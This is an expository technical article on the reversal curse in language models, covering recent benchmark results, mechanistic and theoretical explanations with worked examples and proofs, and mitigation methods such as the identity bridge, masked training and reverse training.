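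It is unclear how much ordinary text helps reduce the reversal curse. Berglund's team gives the example of a passage that calls Valentina Tereshkova the first woman in space and then continues "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova later became…". Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that such a passage may teach little, because her name is already in the context. However, *RECALL* (2025) studies naturally occurring patterns in pretraining data that do reduce the reversal curse.

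Gwern said he would be surprised if fixing the reversal failure produced large gains on any benchmark not built to require reversal. He allowed a possible exception for trivia questions, whose writers reverse facts to make the questions harder.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

The GPT-4 scores of 2023 no longer describe the best models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two entities. A direct question asks for the entity that comes later in the source passage, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes earlier. If the passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where they played it, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

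The researchers separated facts a model lacks from facts it has but cannot recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the later entity when given the original passage up to that point, or when asked about it right after that passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Among its stored facts, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions when it had to reply at once. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions.

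When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its score rose by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Reasoning-trained models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored.

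On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the direct one, and for nine of the 13 models it was easier. The researchers infer that models store the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But storing it in only one direction could produce the same scores, and could also explain Lin's multiple-choice results on the invented celebrities.

These results also bear on the long-tail argument. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 99.5% of the popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Rare facts are therefore harder to recall even when the model has stored them. This comparison does not isolate the effect of word order, which would require knowing whether the gap between direct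 and reverse questions is wider for rare facts.

The 9-point gap is not directly comparable to the near-total failures of 2023, because the two tests measure different things. Calderon's team took the order of each fact from one Wikipedia passage, and a frontier model's training data probably contains many of these facts in the other order too. The benchmark also includes reverse questions by design, much like the trivia that Gwern exempted from his prediction, so it does not settle that prediction.

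The failure persists when researchers control the order in which facts appear in training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Google's 2025 model Gemma 3 4B on invented facts, some of which appeared only in the forward order. After ordinary next-token training, the model's accuracy on those facts in reverse was near 0%. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a near-zero success rate on reversal for a pretrained one-billion-weight model fine-tuned only on forward facts. Both models are small, but Lampinen's group found the same failure in Gemini 1.5 Flash.

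Coda-Forno's team also trained a small model from scratch on a miniature world of 20,000 facts, built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own reverse. The model saw 19,800 of the facts in both orders and the other 200 in only one. Its accuracy on the reverse of those 200 was still close to zero. Since small models fail so completely on facts they saw in one order, the good scores of frontier models on Wikipedia facts probably come more from text that states those facts both ways than from any general ability to reverse what they have learned.

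## Why the weights change in one direction only

The usual explanation for the reversal curse is that training on "A is B" changes only the weights that lead from A to B. Berglund and colleagues sketch this idea near the end of their paper. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the update may slightly alter its representation of Barrington to include information about the film. A rational learner would also alter its representation of the film to include information about Barrington. Gradient updates do not do this because they are "myopic". An update depends on the probability the model gave to the film after the name, not on anything the model may have to predict later.

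According to a footnote, a model could in principle learn over the course of pretraining to store information about two entities symmetrically, so that training on a fact in one order would also teach the other. The sketch therefore explains why reversal isn't automatic, but not why models fail to learn it from trillions of tokens of text in which writers often state facts in both orders.

Berglund's team also cites studies of how networks store facts. Kevin Meng's group developed a method for editing single facts inside a model and found that editing a fact in one direction did not change it in the other. Mor Geva's group concluded that a network's feed-forward (multilayer perceptron) layers store each fact as a directed pair, with a key that matches the input and a value that makes the right output more probable.

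### The lookup-table argument

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, made a similar argument in more detail in a thread from September 2023. He compares a learned fact to an entry in "an asymmetric look-up table". The entry from A to B is separate from the entry from B to A, and training on one does not change the other.

Nanda's example is the sentence that names Tom Cruise's mother. To produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the network has to recognise one name out of all possible names and connect it to another. He thinks this happens in stages. In an early layer, an attention head, which is a component that copies information between positions in the text, brings "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". At that position, a neuron in a feed-forward layer responds to the combination of the two tokens. Its output raises the score of "Mary" as the next token and encodes that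 "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" should follow. Attention heads in later layers carry this information forward once the model has written "Mary".

Every such neuron has input weights, which determine what it responds to, and output weights, which determine what it promotes. The model relies on input weights and early layers to recognise "Tom Cruise", and on output weights and late layers to produce the name. Training on the forward fact strengthens a connection from the input side of Cruise's name to the output side of his mother's. A reverse query needs a connection from the input side of her name to the output side of his, which depends on different weights.

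The argument also explains why models can easily reverse a fact in the prompt. If the prompt contains "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer", an attention head can find the subject of that sentence and copy it. The copying works for any name, so the network does not need an entry for this one. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* adds that a network has limited capacity, and that storing facts under a name as rare as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's does little to reduce training loss.

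Nanda offered this as intuition and did not test it on a model. He also wrote that he could not see a reasonable way for a network to implement the symmetry. A reader suggested a way but admitted it was not reasonable. If two names refer to the same thing, the network could represent them as vectors that point in opposite directions and treat "is" as multiplication by −1, which turns each name's vector into the other's. The scheme fails when three names refer to the same thing. But it shows that a network can represent a symmetric fact in at least some cases, which leaves open why training does not produce such a representation.

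### A worked example

A very small model shows the asymmetry exactly. Suppose that a language has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and that the model predicts each token from the one before it. The whole model is a table $W$ of scores, with one column for each input token and one row for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores in a column into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{W_{yx}}}{\sum_{v} e^{W_{vx}}}.$$

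If all the scores start at zero, every next token has a probability of 0.25.

Now the model trains on the text "A then B", with loss $-\log p(B \mid A)$. In column A, the gradient for each row $y$ is $p(y \mid A)$, minus 1 if $y$ is B. In every other column the gradient is zero, because the loss does not depend on those scores. With a learning rate of 1, one step therefore adds $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ to the score for B in column A and subtracts 0.25 from each of the other three scores in that column.

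| Next token | Score after A | Probability after A | Score after B | Probability after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | +0.75 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.25 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | −0.25 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.25 |

*The four-token model after one update on "A then B".*

The probability of B given A has risen from 0.25 to about 0.475. A second step raises it to about 0.65, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 1. Column B stays at zero, so the probability of A given B remains 0.25, the same as a random guess. This matches the log-probability test on GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

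In real text, something usually follows B. If the training text is "A, B, C", the same update also raises the score for C and lowers the score for A in column B. The probability of A given B then falls from 0.25 to about 0.175.

The table also suggests why Chaudhry's team saw no benefit from training Gemini to output every celebrity's name. An example that asks for a name without giving a description raises the score for A in another prompt's column, but it does not change the description's column, which the reverse query uses.

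A general condition determines whether training in one direction can help in the other. Let $L_{\text{fwd}}$ be the loss on the forward fact and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the reverse query. After a small update on the forward fact, with learning rate $\eta$, the reverse loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta \; \nabla L_{\text{rev}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{fwd}}.$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the forward update helps the reverse query. This requires the two losses to depend on some of the same weights and push them in broadly the same direction. In the four-token table, one gradient is zero outside column A and the other is zero outside column B, so the dot product is zero.

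Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, apply this condition to models that fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In these models, the two gradients do overlap. For comparison, the researchers trained a one-layer autoregressive model on pairs of matching letters, such as "d" and "D", placed among filler symbols. The model scored at least 99.8% in the trained order and 0% in reverse at all four text lengths they tried.

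### Proofs for simple models

Real networks represent each token as a vector, called an embedding, rather than storing facts in a table with separate columns. Tokens may share parts of their vectors, so an update on A could affect B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove that the asymmetry persists despite this in two simplified models.

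One model is bilinear. It gives token $y$ after token $x$ the score $x^\top \Theta\, y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the tokens' embeddings, which are fixed random vectors with $d$ coordinates, and $\Theta$ is a learned matrix. The training data contain pairs such as authors and their books. The model trains on both orders of every pair but one, so it has many examples from which to learn that the relation is reversible. It trains on the remaining pair in one order and is tested on the other. If each token's embedding is instead all zeros except for a 1 in a coordinate no other token uses, this model is the same as the four-token table.

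For random embeddings, Zhu and colleagues compare the two losses over the whole course of training. Let $L$ be the training loss and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the reversed pair, with the subscript 0 for their values at the start and $t$ for a later time. If the embeddings have enough coordinates, then with high probability

$$\frac{L_{\text{rev},t}}{L_{\text{rev},0}} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{L_t}{L_0}\right)^{\epsilon},$$

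where $\epsilon$ can be any small positive number, though a smaller $\epsilon$ requires more coordinates. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and that training cuts the loss to a millionth of its starting value. The reversal loss is then still at least 87% of what it was. The number of coordinates matters because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and an update for one token then hardly affects the others. The proof requires a very large number of coordinates, but in the researchers' experiments a number on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size was enough.

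The result also holds if $\Theta$ comes from earlier training, as long as the model initially assigns the new facts roughly chance probability. This matches the celebrity experiments.

The other model is a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, but with only one layer. It trains on three-token sentences made up of an entity, a symbol for either the forward relation or its reverse, and a second entity. When all weights start at zero, the probability of each trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the untrained reverse answer never rises above $1/M$, the probability of a random guess from a vocabulary of $M$ tokens.

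This proof relies on strong assumptions. The simplified transformer attends only to the first entity, not to the relation symbol after it, so its prediction depends only on that entity's row in a table of scores. Seeing pairs in both orders therefore cannot teach the model how the two relations are connected.

Zhu and colleagues addressed this by testing a much larger model, a 24-layer transformer with the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT-2 and a vocabulary of 800 tokens. They trained the model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one, then tested it on the missing order of those 60. On average over ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform random guess on the missing ones.

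They also gave the network each entity alone and read off the score it had learned for every possible partner. The scores were high in both directions for the 140 pairs, but for the 60 pairs they were high in the trained direction and close to zero in the other. Deep networks can use relations, and this one had 140 examples of how the two relations were connected, so the simplifications in the proof do not explain the failure.

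The four-token table would learn the reverse fact if training forced its entry for "B after A" to equal its entry for "A after B". Zhu and colleagues explain why nobody trains language models this way. If the rule applied to all relations, a model trained on "John is tall" would learn to produce "tall is John". There are too many reversible pairs of relations to write the constraint by hand for each one.

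### Weights that are products

Zhu and colleagues also simplify the weights by treating the table of scores as a single block of numbers, each of which training can change independently. In a real transformer, the table is the product of several matrices. With two matrices, $W = U V^\top$, and the score for output token $y$ after input token $x$ is the dot product of a vector for $y$ from $U$ and a vector for $x$ from $V$. Each vector affects a whole row or column of scores, so an update can change entries that the training data never involve. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this could connect the two directions of a fact, but in their experiments they found that the connection was weak.

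The simplification may still matter. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, compared the two versions of a one-layer model on another kind of inference, such as guessing which language people speak from the city they live in. Both versions can represent the same tables and both learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices could make the inference. The version with a single matrix kept every entry at zero unless the training data required otherwise. Huang and colleagues therefore advise caution about proofs that merge the matrices, including the one by Zhu's team.

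The difference comes from the solution that gradient descent reaches. Usually many tables fit the training data, and gradient descent moves toward a particular one, a tendency called implicit bias. In both versions it moves toward a table that is small by some measure and still gives every correct answer a score at least 1 higher than each rival, but the measure of size differs between the two.

For a single matrix, the measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Setting every unnecessary entry to zero keeps it small. For a product of two matrices, the measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the product's singular values, which describe how much it stretches space along its main directions. A matrix whose columns are all copies of one another stretches space in only one direction, so it has one non-zero singular value. A matrix with a repeated pattern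 can therefore have a smaller nuclear norm than one with more zeros.

Ma and colleagues applied this result to reversal. They consider a one-layer transformer with separate output and value matrices, trained on forward facts about $N \ge 2$ couples, such as "Alice's husband is Bob". They prove that the table with the smallest nuclear norm still contains nothing about the reverse direction, so when the model has to name Bob's wife, it gives every candidate exactly the same score. The reversal curse therefore does not result from merging the matrices, at least in this small model.

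### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues also found a way to change this outcome. They add training items that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call these items the identity bridge, a term from *Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025), which introduced it to help models answer two-hop questions. The items contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which table is the smallest. Ma and colleagues prove that the model then answers every reverse query correctly.

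A table with two rows and two columns shows the main idea. Let the columns stand for the input, Alice or Bob, and the rows for the output, Alice or Bob:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 in the lower left is the forward fact, Bob given Alice. The two entries on the diagonal come from the identity bridge, Alice given Alice and Bob given Bob. The entry $x$ in the upper right is the reverse fact, Alice given Bob, which no training item mentions. For values of $x$ up to 1, the nuclear norm of this matrix is

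$$\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}.$$

The norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$, falls to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, and then grows again. Filling in the missing entry makes the two columns identical, so the table with the smallest norm includes the reverse fact.

The same calculation shows why the other cases fail. Without the identity bridge, the diagonal entries can be zero. The nuclear norm is then $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$. If the model learns a single matrix instead of a product, the Frobenius norm applies. Even with the bridge, that norm is $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$, which is also smallest at $x = 0$. The bridge therefore works only if the model also has the right implicit bias.

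This simplified example has only one couple and sets the three known entries to exactly 1, while training requires only that correct answers score higher than the alternatives by some margin. It also leaves out the relations, without which the model could not tell whether a question about Bob asks for his name or his wife.

In the full model, an answer's score is the sum of a part that depends on the entity and a part that depends on the relation. After "Alice" and "husband", the model must score Bob above Alice, but after "Alice" and "name", it must score Alice above Bob. Only the relation differs, so the part for "husband" must score every husband above every wife, by at least twice the required margin. Ma and colleagues represent "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the part for "wife" scores every wife above every husband by the same amount. The relation therefore selects the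 wives as a group, and the entry $x$ determines which wife is the answer.

The proof therefore assumes that "wife" and "husband" are opposites, which a real model would have to learn. Ma and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to word embeddings, where the difference between two vectors often corresponds to a relation. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". A pretrained model may well represent common relations in roughly this way, but it is less clear that it does so for an arbitrary description, such as being the director of a certain film.

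Ma and colleagues also fix how much attention the model pays to each token and give each entity its own coordinate. They trained a one-layer transformer on ten pairs under these conditions, and the results matched their predictions. Without the identity bridge, the model did no better on reverse queries than before training. When they added the bridge, the model answered all of the reverse queries correctly, and its learned weights had the pattern that the proof describes.

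### A test on a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a real language model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples, made by pairing real first names at random. A second task used parents and children. The model learned to answer forward questions, such as "The husband of Alice is?", perfectly, but this alone did not enable it to answer the reverse questions.

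Training on the plain identity bridge, with items such as "The name of Alice is?" and the answer "Alice", did not teach the model to name Bob's wife. Instead, the model often copied the name in the question. By the end of training, it answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob" in about 60% of cases.

The researchers then rewrote the items. For each couple, the new training set contains three questions with their answers:

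- "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Bob". This is the forward fact, and it appears six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice". This replaces "The name of Alice is Alice".
- "The name of Bob is?", with the answer "Bob".

The test question is "The wife of Bob is?", and the right answer is "Alice". After this training, the model answered nearly 50% of the reverse questions correctly on both tasks. Random guessing among the 100 candidates would give 1%. An abstract by Ma and colleagues on the ICLR 2026 website gives the success rate as 40%.

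The new wording refers to the same person as both "Alice's husband" and "Bob". In training, "Alice's husband" appears with a name and a wife, while "Bob" appears with only a name. Since both have the name "Bob", a model could infer that they also have the same wife. Ma and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, this problem is equivalent to the original one and to the problem Huang's team studied, inferring one fact from another that usually goes with it. But the two wordings gave very different results in Llama, so the one-layer theory leaves out something important about how real models process text.

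The result is also sensitive to the conditions of training. One of them is the length of the names:

| Kind of name | Example | Tokens | Reverse questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "34" | 1 | nearly 100% |
| Common name | "Sophia" | 2 | about 50% |
| Longer name | "Catalina" | 3 | about 10% |

*Results from Ma and colleagues on the husband-and-wife task.*

In the theory, every entity is a single token, and the method works almost perfectly when the entities are single tokens in the real model too. But many real names and nearly all descriptions take several tokens, and the trend suggests the method would do poorly on them. For example, the description of the invented celebrity who directed "A Journey Through Time" is much longer than three tokens.

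Another condition is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every update. Weight decay pushes a product of matrices toward a small nuclear norm, so the theory predicts it should help. It did, but only within a range. Accuracy was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, between 42% and 55% with values from 0.20 to 0.40, and 33% with 0.45. The researchers chose the best combination from six learning rates and three values of weight decay, so the 50% figure is closer to a best case than a typical one.

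Accuracy also depended on repetition, and was highest when the forward fact appeared six times as often as the other items. The researchers think the forward facts should supply most of the learning and the bridge should only steer it. They also put all the items about one couple in the same update, though related sentences rarely appear so close together in ordinary text.

Even with the new wording, the model still copied. Within a few updates, it answered nearly all the test questions with the name in the question. The share of copied answers fell to about 10% in the first 200 updates, then slowly grew again as training continued. Ma and colleagues blame this shortcut for the gap between 50% and 100%, and say it is hard to eliminate.

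### Whether the bridge contains reverse data

Ma and colleagues say their method is the first to break the reversal curse in an autoregressive model without reversing the training data or changing the model or its training objective. That is true only if "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" doesn't count as reverse data.

This does not meet the standard that Berglund's team set for a counterexample, because no training item gives Bob's name and then Alice's. The training item used here is also true whoever the husband is, so it adds no information about the couple.

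But the item does make Alice's name a prediction target after the word "wife". The model also learns from the forward items that "Alice's husband" is Bob. If its representation of "Alice's husband" comes to resemble that of "Bob", an update that makes "Alice" more probable after "the wife of Alice's husband" also makes it more probable after "the wife of Bob". In effect, the model is then trained on the reverse fact, with a description of Bob in place of his name. This would fit the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that masked training produced no reversal at all if the source entity was never a prediction target.

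Making Alice's name a prediction target is not enough, however, since "The name of Alice is Alice" also does this and it failed. In the item that worked, the model has to predict Alice's name from a reference to her husband. This item is much closer to a reverse fact than the term "identity" suggests, though the model still has to connect "Alice's husband" with "Bob" by itself, which Llama did about half the time.

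All 100 couples had their own bridge items in training, so the experiment does not test whether a model can learn from some couples that marriage works in both directions and apply this to others. Writing the items also requires knowing that "wife" is the reverse of "husband". A template could produce them without naming the husband, but the forward fact already includes his name, so writing "Bob's wife is Alice" would be about as easy.

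## Factorization, and training on text in other orders

The identity bridge adds specially written sentences to the training set. Most other attempts to remove the reversal curse involve training the model on the same text in a different order. These attempts are based on an explanation of the curse in terms of probabilities instead of weights.

### One probability, two products

Suppose that a text contains a name A and a description B. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of finding both in two ways:

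$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B).$$

Each way of splitting the probability is a factorization. An autoregressive model trained on name-first sentences learns the two factors in the middle, which describe how often each name begins a text and which description follows it. Answering a reverse query requires something like the last factor, $P(A \mid B)$.

Because the two products are equal, the factors that the model has learned determine the missing one. Extracting it takes a search, though. Take 1,000 invented people who are equally likely to appear, each with a description that fits nobody else. Every name then has $P(A) = 0.001$, and $P(B \mid A)$ is 1 for the right description and 0 for any other. Bayes' rule gives

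$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A)\,P(B \mid A)}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} P(A_i)\,P(B \mid A_i)} = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 999 \times 0.001 \times 0} = 1.$$

The answer is certain, but finding it means summing 1,000 terms. Each term requires putting a name in front of the description, running the model and reading off the probability. Only one term is nonzero, and nothing in the description shows which.

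Small errors also add up in this sum. If the model gives the description a probability of 0.9 after the right name and 0.0001 after each wrong one, the right name ends up with a probability of 0.90. With a million names instead of 1,000, the right name would still rank first, but its probability would be less than 0.01. *RECALL* points out that the search is infeasible for arbitrary text, because the candidates are all possible sequences of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ sequences of length five.

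A model that answers a question immediately makes one prediction from the text in its context, without running this search. Multiple-choice options, or a list of candidates that the model writes first, move part of the search into the context.

Name-first training also doesn't reward the model for answering correctly when a text begins with the description. Suppose two models have both learned the 1,000 sentences perfectly. Each starts a text with one of the names at random and follows it with the right description, so each has a loss of $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$ on every training text. When a text begins with a description, one model always continues with the right name, and the other picks any of the 1,000 names. Their training losses are identical, since no training text begins that way. If training favors one model over the other, the cause must be something else, such as the implicit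 bias of gradient descent or what the model learned in pretraining.

### Two strings, one fact

The reversal curse is consistent with the chain rule. In the equation above, $P(A \mid B)$ is the probability that A came *before* a B that appears later in the same text, while a reverse query asks which name comes *after* B. "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and probability theory does not require them to be equally likely. If people write 95 sentences that begin with Barrington's name for every five that begin with her film, a perfect model of their writing would make the first order 19 times as probable as the second.

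The two orders can also serve different purposes, since a writer usually begins with what the reader already knows. Because natural reversals can differ in this way, Coda-Forno and colleagues do not expect a model to represent both orders identically.

*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) uses a measure of how easily one could tell a stream of text from the same stream run backwards. The measure is above zero for natural language. English, for example, has many words with "qu" and very few with "uq". But the next-token loss has no preferred direction. Reversing every text in a corpus leaves the training problem the same apart from a relabelling of tokens and positions, and models trained from scratch on reversed text learn about as well as ordinary ones. Sahasrabudhe suspects that this symmetry contributes to the reversal curse, but offers no experiment.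 The symmetry concerns a model that trains and answers in the same direction, so it implies little about one that trains on text in one order and has to answer in the other.

The log-probability test on GPT-3 only compares the right name with a wrong one, so a model could pass it even if it assigned description-first sentences a lower probability than name-first ones.

### The factorization curse

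Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, extend the idea from two items to a whole text. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ factorizations, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens. For ten tokens that is 3,628,800 orders, and ordinary training uses one. Let $\sigma_0$ be the order used in training and $\sigma$ another order. A model $p_\theta$ suffers from the factorization curse if

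$$\prod_{t} p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_{t} p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)}),$$

where $x_{\sigma(<t)}$ stands for the tokens that come before step $t$ in the order $\sigma$. Read literally, almost every trained model meets this definition, because two long products of estimated probabilities will hardly ever agree exactly. The useful case is the one that the researchers single out, where a model is excellent in the training order and poor in another.

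The team compared four kinds of training. The first was ordinary left-to-right prediction, and the second added a copy of each text with its tokens in reverse order. The other two hid some tokens and trained the model to predict them from the text on both sides. One hid a fixed share of the tokens, such as 15%, and the other hid a share drawn at random for each text, anywhere from none to all. Hiding a random share amounts to training on all the factorizations at once.

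| Test | Direction | Left to right | With token-reversed copies | Fixed-share masking | Random-share masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol pairs | forward | 100 | 100 | 21 | 100 |
| | backward | 0 | 0 | 22 | 100 |
| Invented biographies | forward | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| | backward | 0 | 0 | 8 | 68 |
| WikiReversal | forward | 14 | – | 3.4 | 11 |
| | backward | 4.3 | – | 2.7 | 7.9 |

*Exact-match accuracy (%) in the experiments of Kitouni and colleagues. The backward question about biographies gives a birth date and asks for the full name.*

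WikiReversal, the most realistic of these tests, is drawn from 1.3 million Wikipedia passages with annotated entities and relations. It includes only relations in which the answer to the backward question comes first in the passage. For a passage about the Italian financier Agostino Magliani, the forward question is where he was born, and the backward question is "Who was born in Laurino?" The models trained on all the passages and on 80% of the questions in both directions, then answered the rest.

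Compared with left-to-right training, random-share masking raised backward accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered forward accuracy by three points. The researchers do not call this a solution. All the models in the table are small, with about 100 million weights, and were trained from scratch. The team also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model, which reached 21% on forward questions and 5.2% on backward ones. Its backward accuracy was about the same as at the start of fine-tuning, so it had learned almost nothing from the passages that helped it answer backward questions.

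Some of the backward questions are ambiguous for a model with general knowledge. The team made sure that each question had only one answer within the dataset, but "Who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah?" has many correct answers outside it. This may have lowered Mistral's score more than the scores of models trained only on the dataset.

In another version of the split, a model could train on the forward question about a fact whose backward question was in the test. Random-share masking then reached 66% forward and 46% backward, compared with 28% and 6.2% for left-to-right training. A short question and its answer are apparently much easier to learn in both directions than a fact inside a paragraph.

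The objective is also hard to optimize, since it includes tasks such as predicting the last word of a novel from a few scattered words. On the biographies, backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

Kitouni and colleagues think the problem extends beyond stored facts. In one puzzle, several paths lead out from a starting point, and the model must write the path that ends at a given point. Only the first step is difficult, because choosing it requires working back from the end. Left-to-right models scored 50%, the same as guessing, while models trained with random-share masking scored 100%.

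### Reversing the text but not the names

The table shows that adding reversed copies of the text did not help at all. Reversal supplies the missing order of names and descriptions, but because these are several tokens long, it also reverses the tokens within them. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, use sentences like "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Reversed word by word, this becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise". A model trained on such text learns to write names from back to front, but at test time it has to write them from front to back.

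Their method keeps names intact. For each training text, the algorithm

1. runs a separate program that finds the names of people, places and other entities;
2. splits the rest of the text into single words;
3. reverses the order of all these pieces, leaving the words inside each name as they were;
4. adds the result to the training set alongside the original.

The example becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise". The model still trains from left to right, but it now has to predict "Cruise" after his mother's name. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language. The model can recognize reversed text by its odd syntax, so learning one language should not interfere with learning the other.

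A variant that needs less computation skips the search for names. It cuts each text at random into segments of up to $k$ tokens, reverses the order of the segments and puts a marker between them. The cuts change each time the model trains on the text, so any particular name stays whole in some of the versions.

The team first tested these methods on 10,000 pairs of items, each a string of made-up code words. The training data included every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse, and the test asked for the missing reversals. Ordinary training scored 0%. Word-by-word reversal scored 95.8% when each item had two words, 16.9% with three and 2.0% with five. Reversing the order while keeping each item whole scored 100% at every length, and so did reversing the order of random segments, if the segments could be at least as long as the items.

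On the celebrity dataset, fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model with random segments raised its accuracy on reversed name-first facts from 0% to 99.0%. On reversed description-first facts, where the model must produce the whole description, accuracy rose from 4.0% to 70.0%. Keeping only names intact gave 89.7% and 6.0%, with the second figure low because the algorithm broke up the descriptions. In general, a model can produce in reverse only what the training text kept in one piece.

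The context that precedes a name in training also matters. On the biographies of 100,000 invented people, a model trained with reversal that kept names intact could give a person's full name from all six attributes 99.0% of the time, but never from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Random-share masking reached 68% on a similar question in Kitouni's experiment, which used a tenth as many people.

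### Reversed text in pretraining

Golovneva's team then pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text. Adding reversed copies doubles the amount of training, so a fair comparison needs two baselines. The reverse-trained models trained on one trillion distinct tokens, once in each direction. The data-matched baseline trained on the same tokens in the forward direction only, which was half as much training. The compute-matched baseline trained on two trillion distinct tokens, which took the same amount of computing as reverse training but twice as much text.

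| Training | Distinct tokens | Parent → celebrity, 1 try | Parent → celebrity, 10 tries | Celebrity → parent, 10 tries | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, compute-matched | 2 trillion | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Forward, data-matched | 1 trillion | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 47.5 |
| Reversed, names partly intact | 1 trillion | 3.6 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 47.6 |
| Reversed, random segments | 1 trillion | 1.6 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

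*Accuracy (%) of the 1.4-billion-weight models of Golovneva and colleagues. With ten tries, one right answer counts as a success.*

GPT-4 did poorly on this kind of parent question in 2023. On a single try, reverse training with names partly intact reached 3.6% accuracy, which is four times that of the compute-matched baseline but still very low. Names were only partly intact because the researchers searched for them in just 5% of the reversed text, since searching all of it would have taken too much computation, and reversed the rest word by word. The models were small and not fine-tuned, and accuracy was still rising when pretraining ended.

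With the same text, adding reversed copies did no harm to average scores on benchmarks of general ability, and reversing random segments raised them by 1.3 points. When the amount of computing was held equal, though, training on fresh text scored 0.6 points higher. Reverse training therefore looks most attractive to a developer who has run out of good text but still has computing to spare.

### Chunks that follow the meaning

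Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University, reached the same conclusion about intact pieces in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*. They first checked whether models fail because they do not understand that "father" and "child" are inverse relations. They trained Llama-7B on 1,513 real celebrities with sentences of the form "A's father is B". The model answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92.5% of the time, even though this question uses the opposite relation word. When the question began with the parent, accuracy was below 10% whichever word it used. The failure therefore came from the order of the names, not the relation word. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study with invented knowledge, also found that order is the problem, and that training on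 facts in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues used another language model, Vicuna-13B, to cut each sentence into phrases. During training, the sentence appeared a third of the time as written, a third with the phrases in reverse order and a third with them shuffled. Accuracy on the parent-first questions rose to about 95%. On Berglund's reversed instructions it rose from 3% to 87%, while forward accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. Cutting the same instructions into fixed five-word pieces gave only 52% in reverse, so it helps to keep meaningful phrases whole.

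### Repetition in ordinary text

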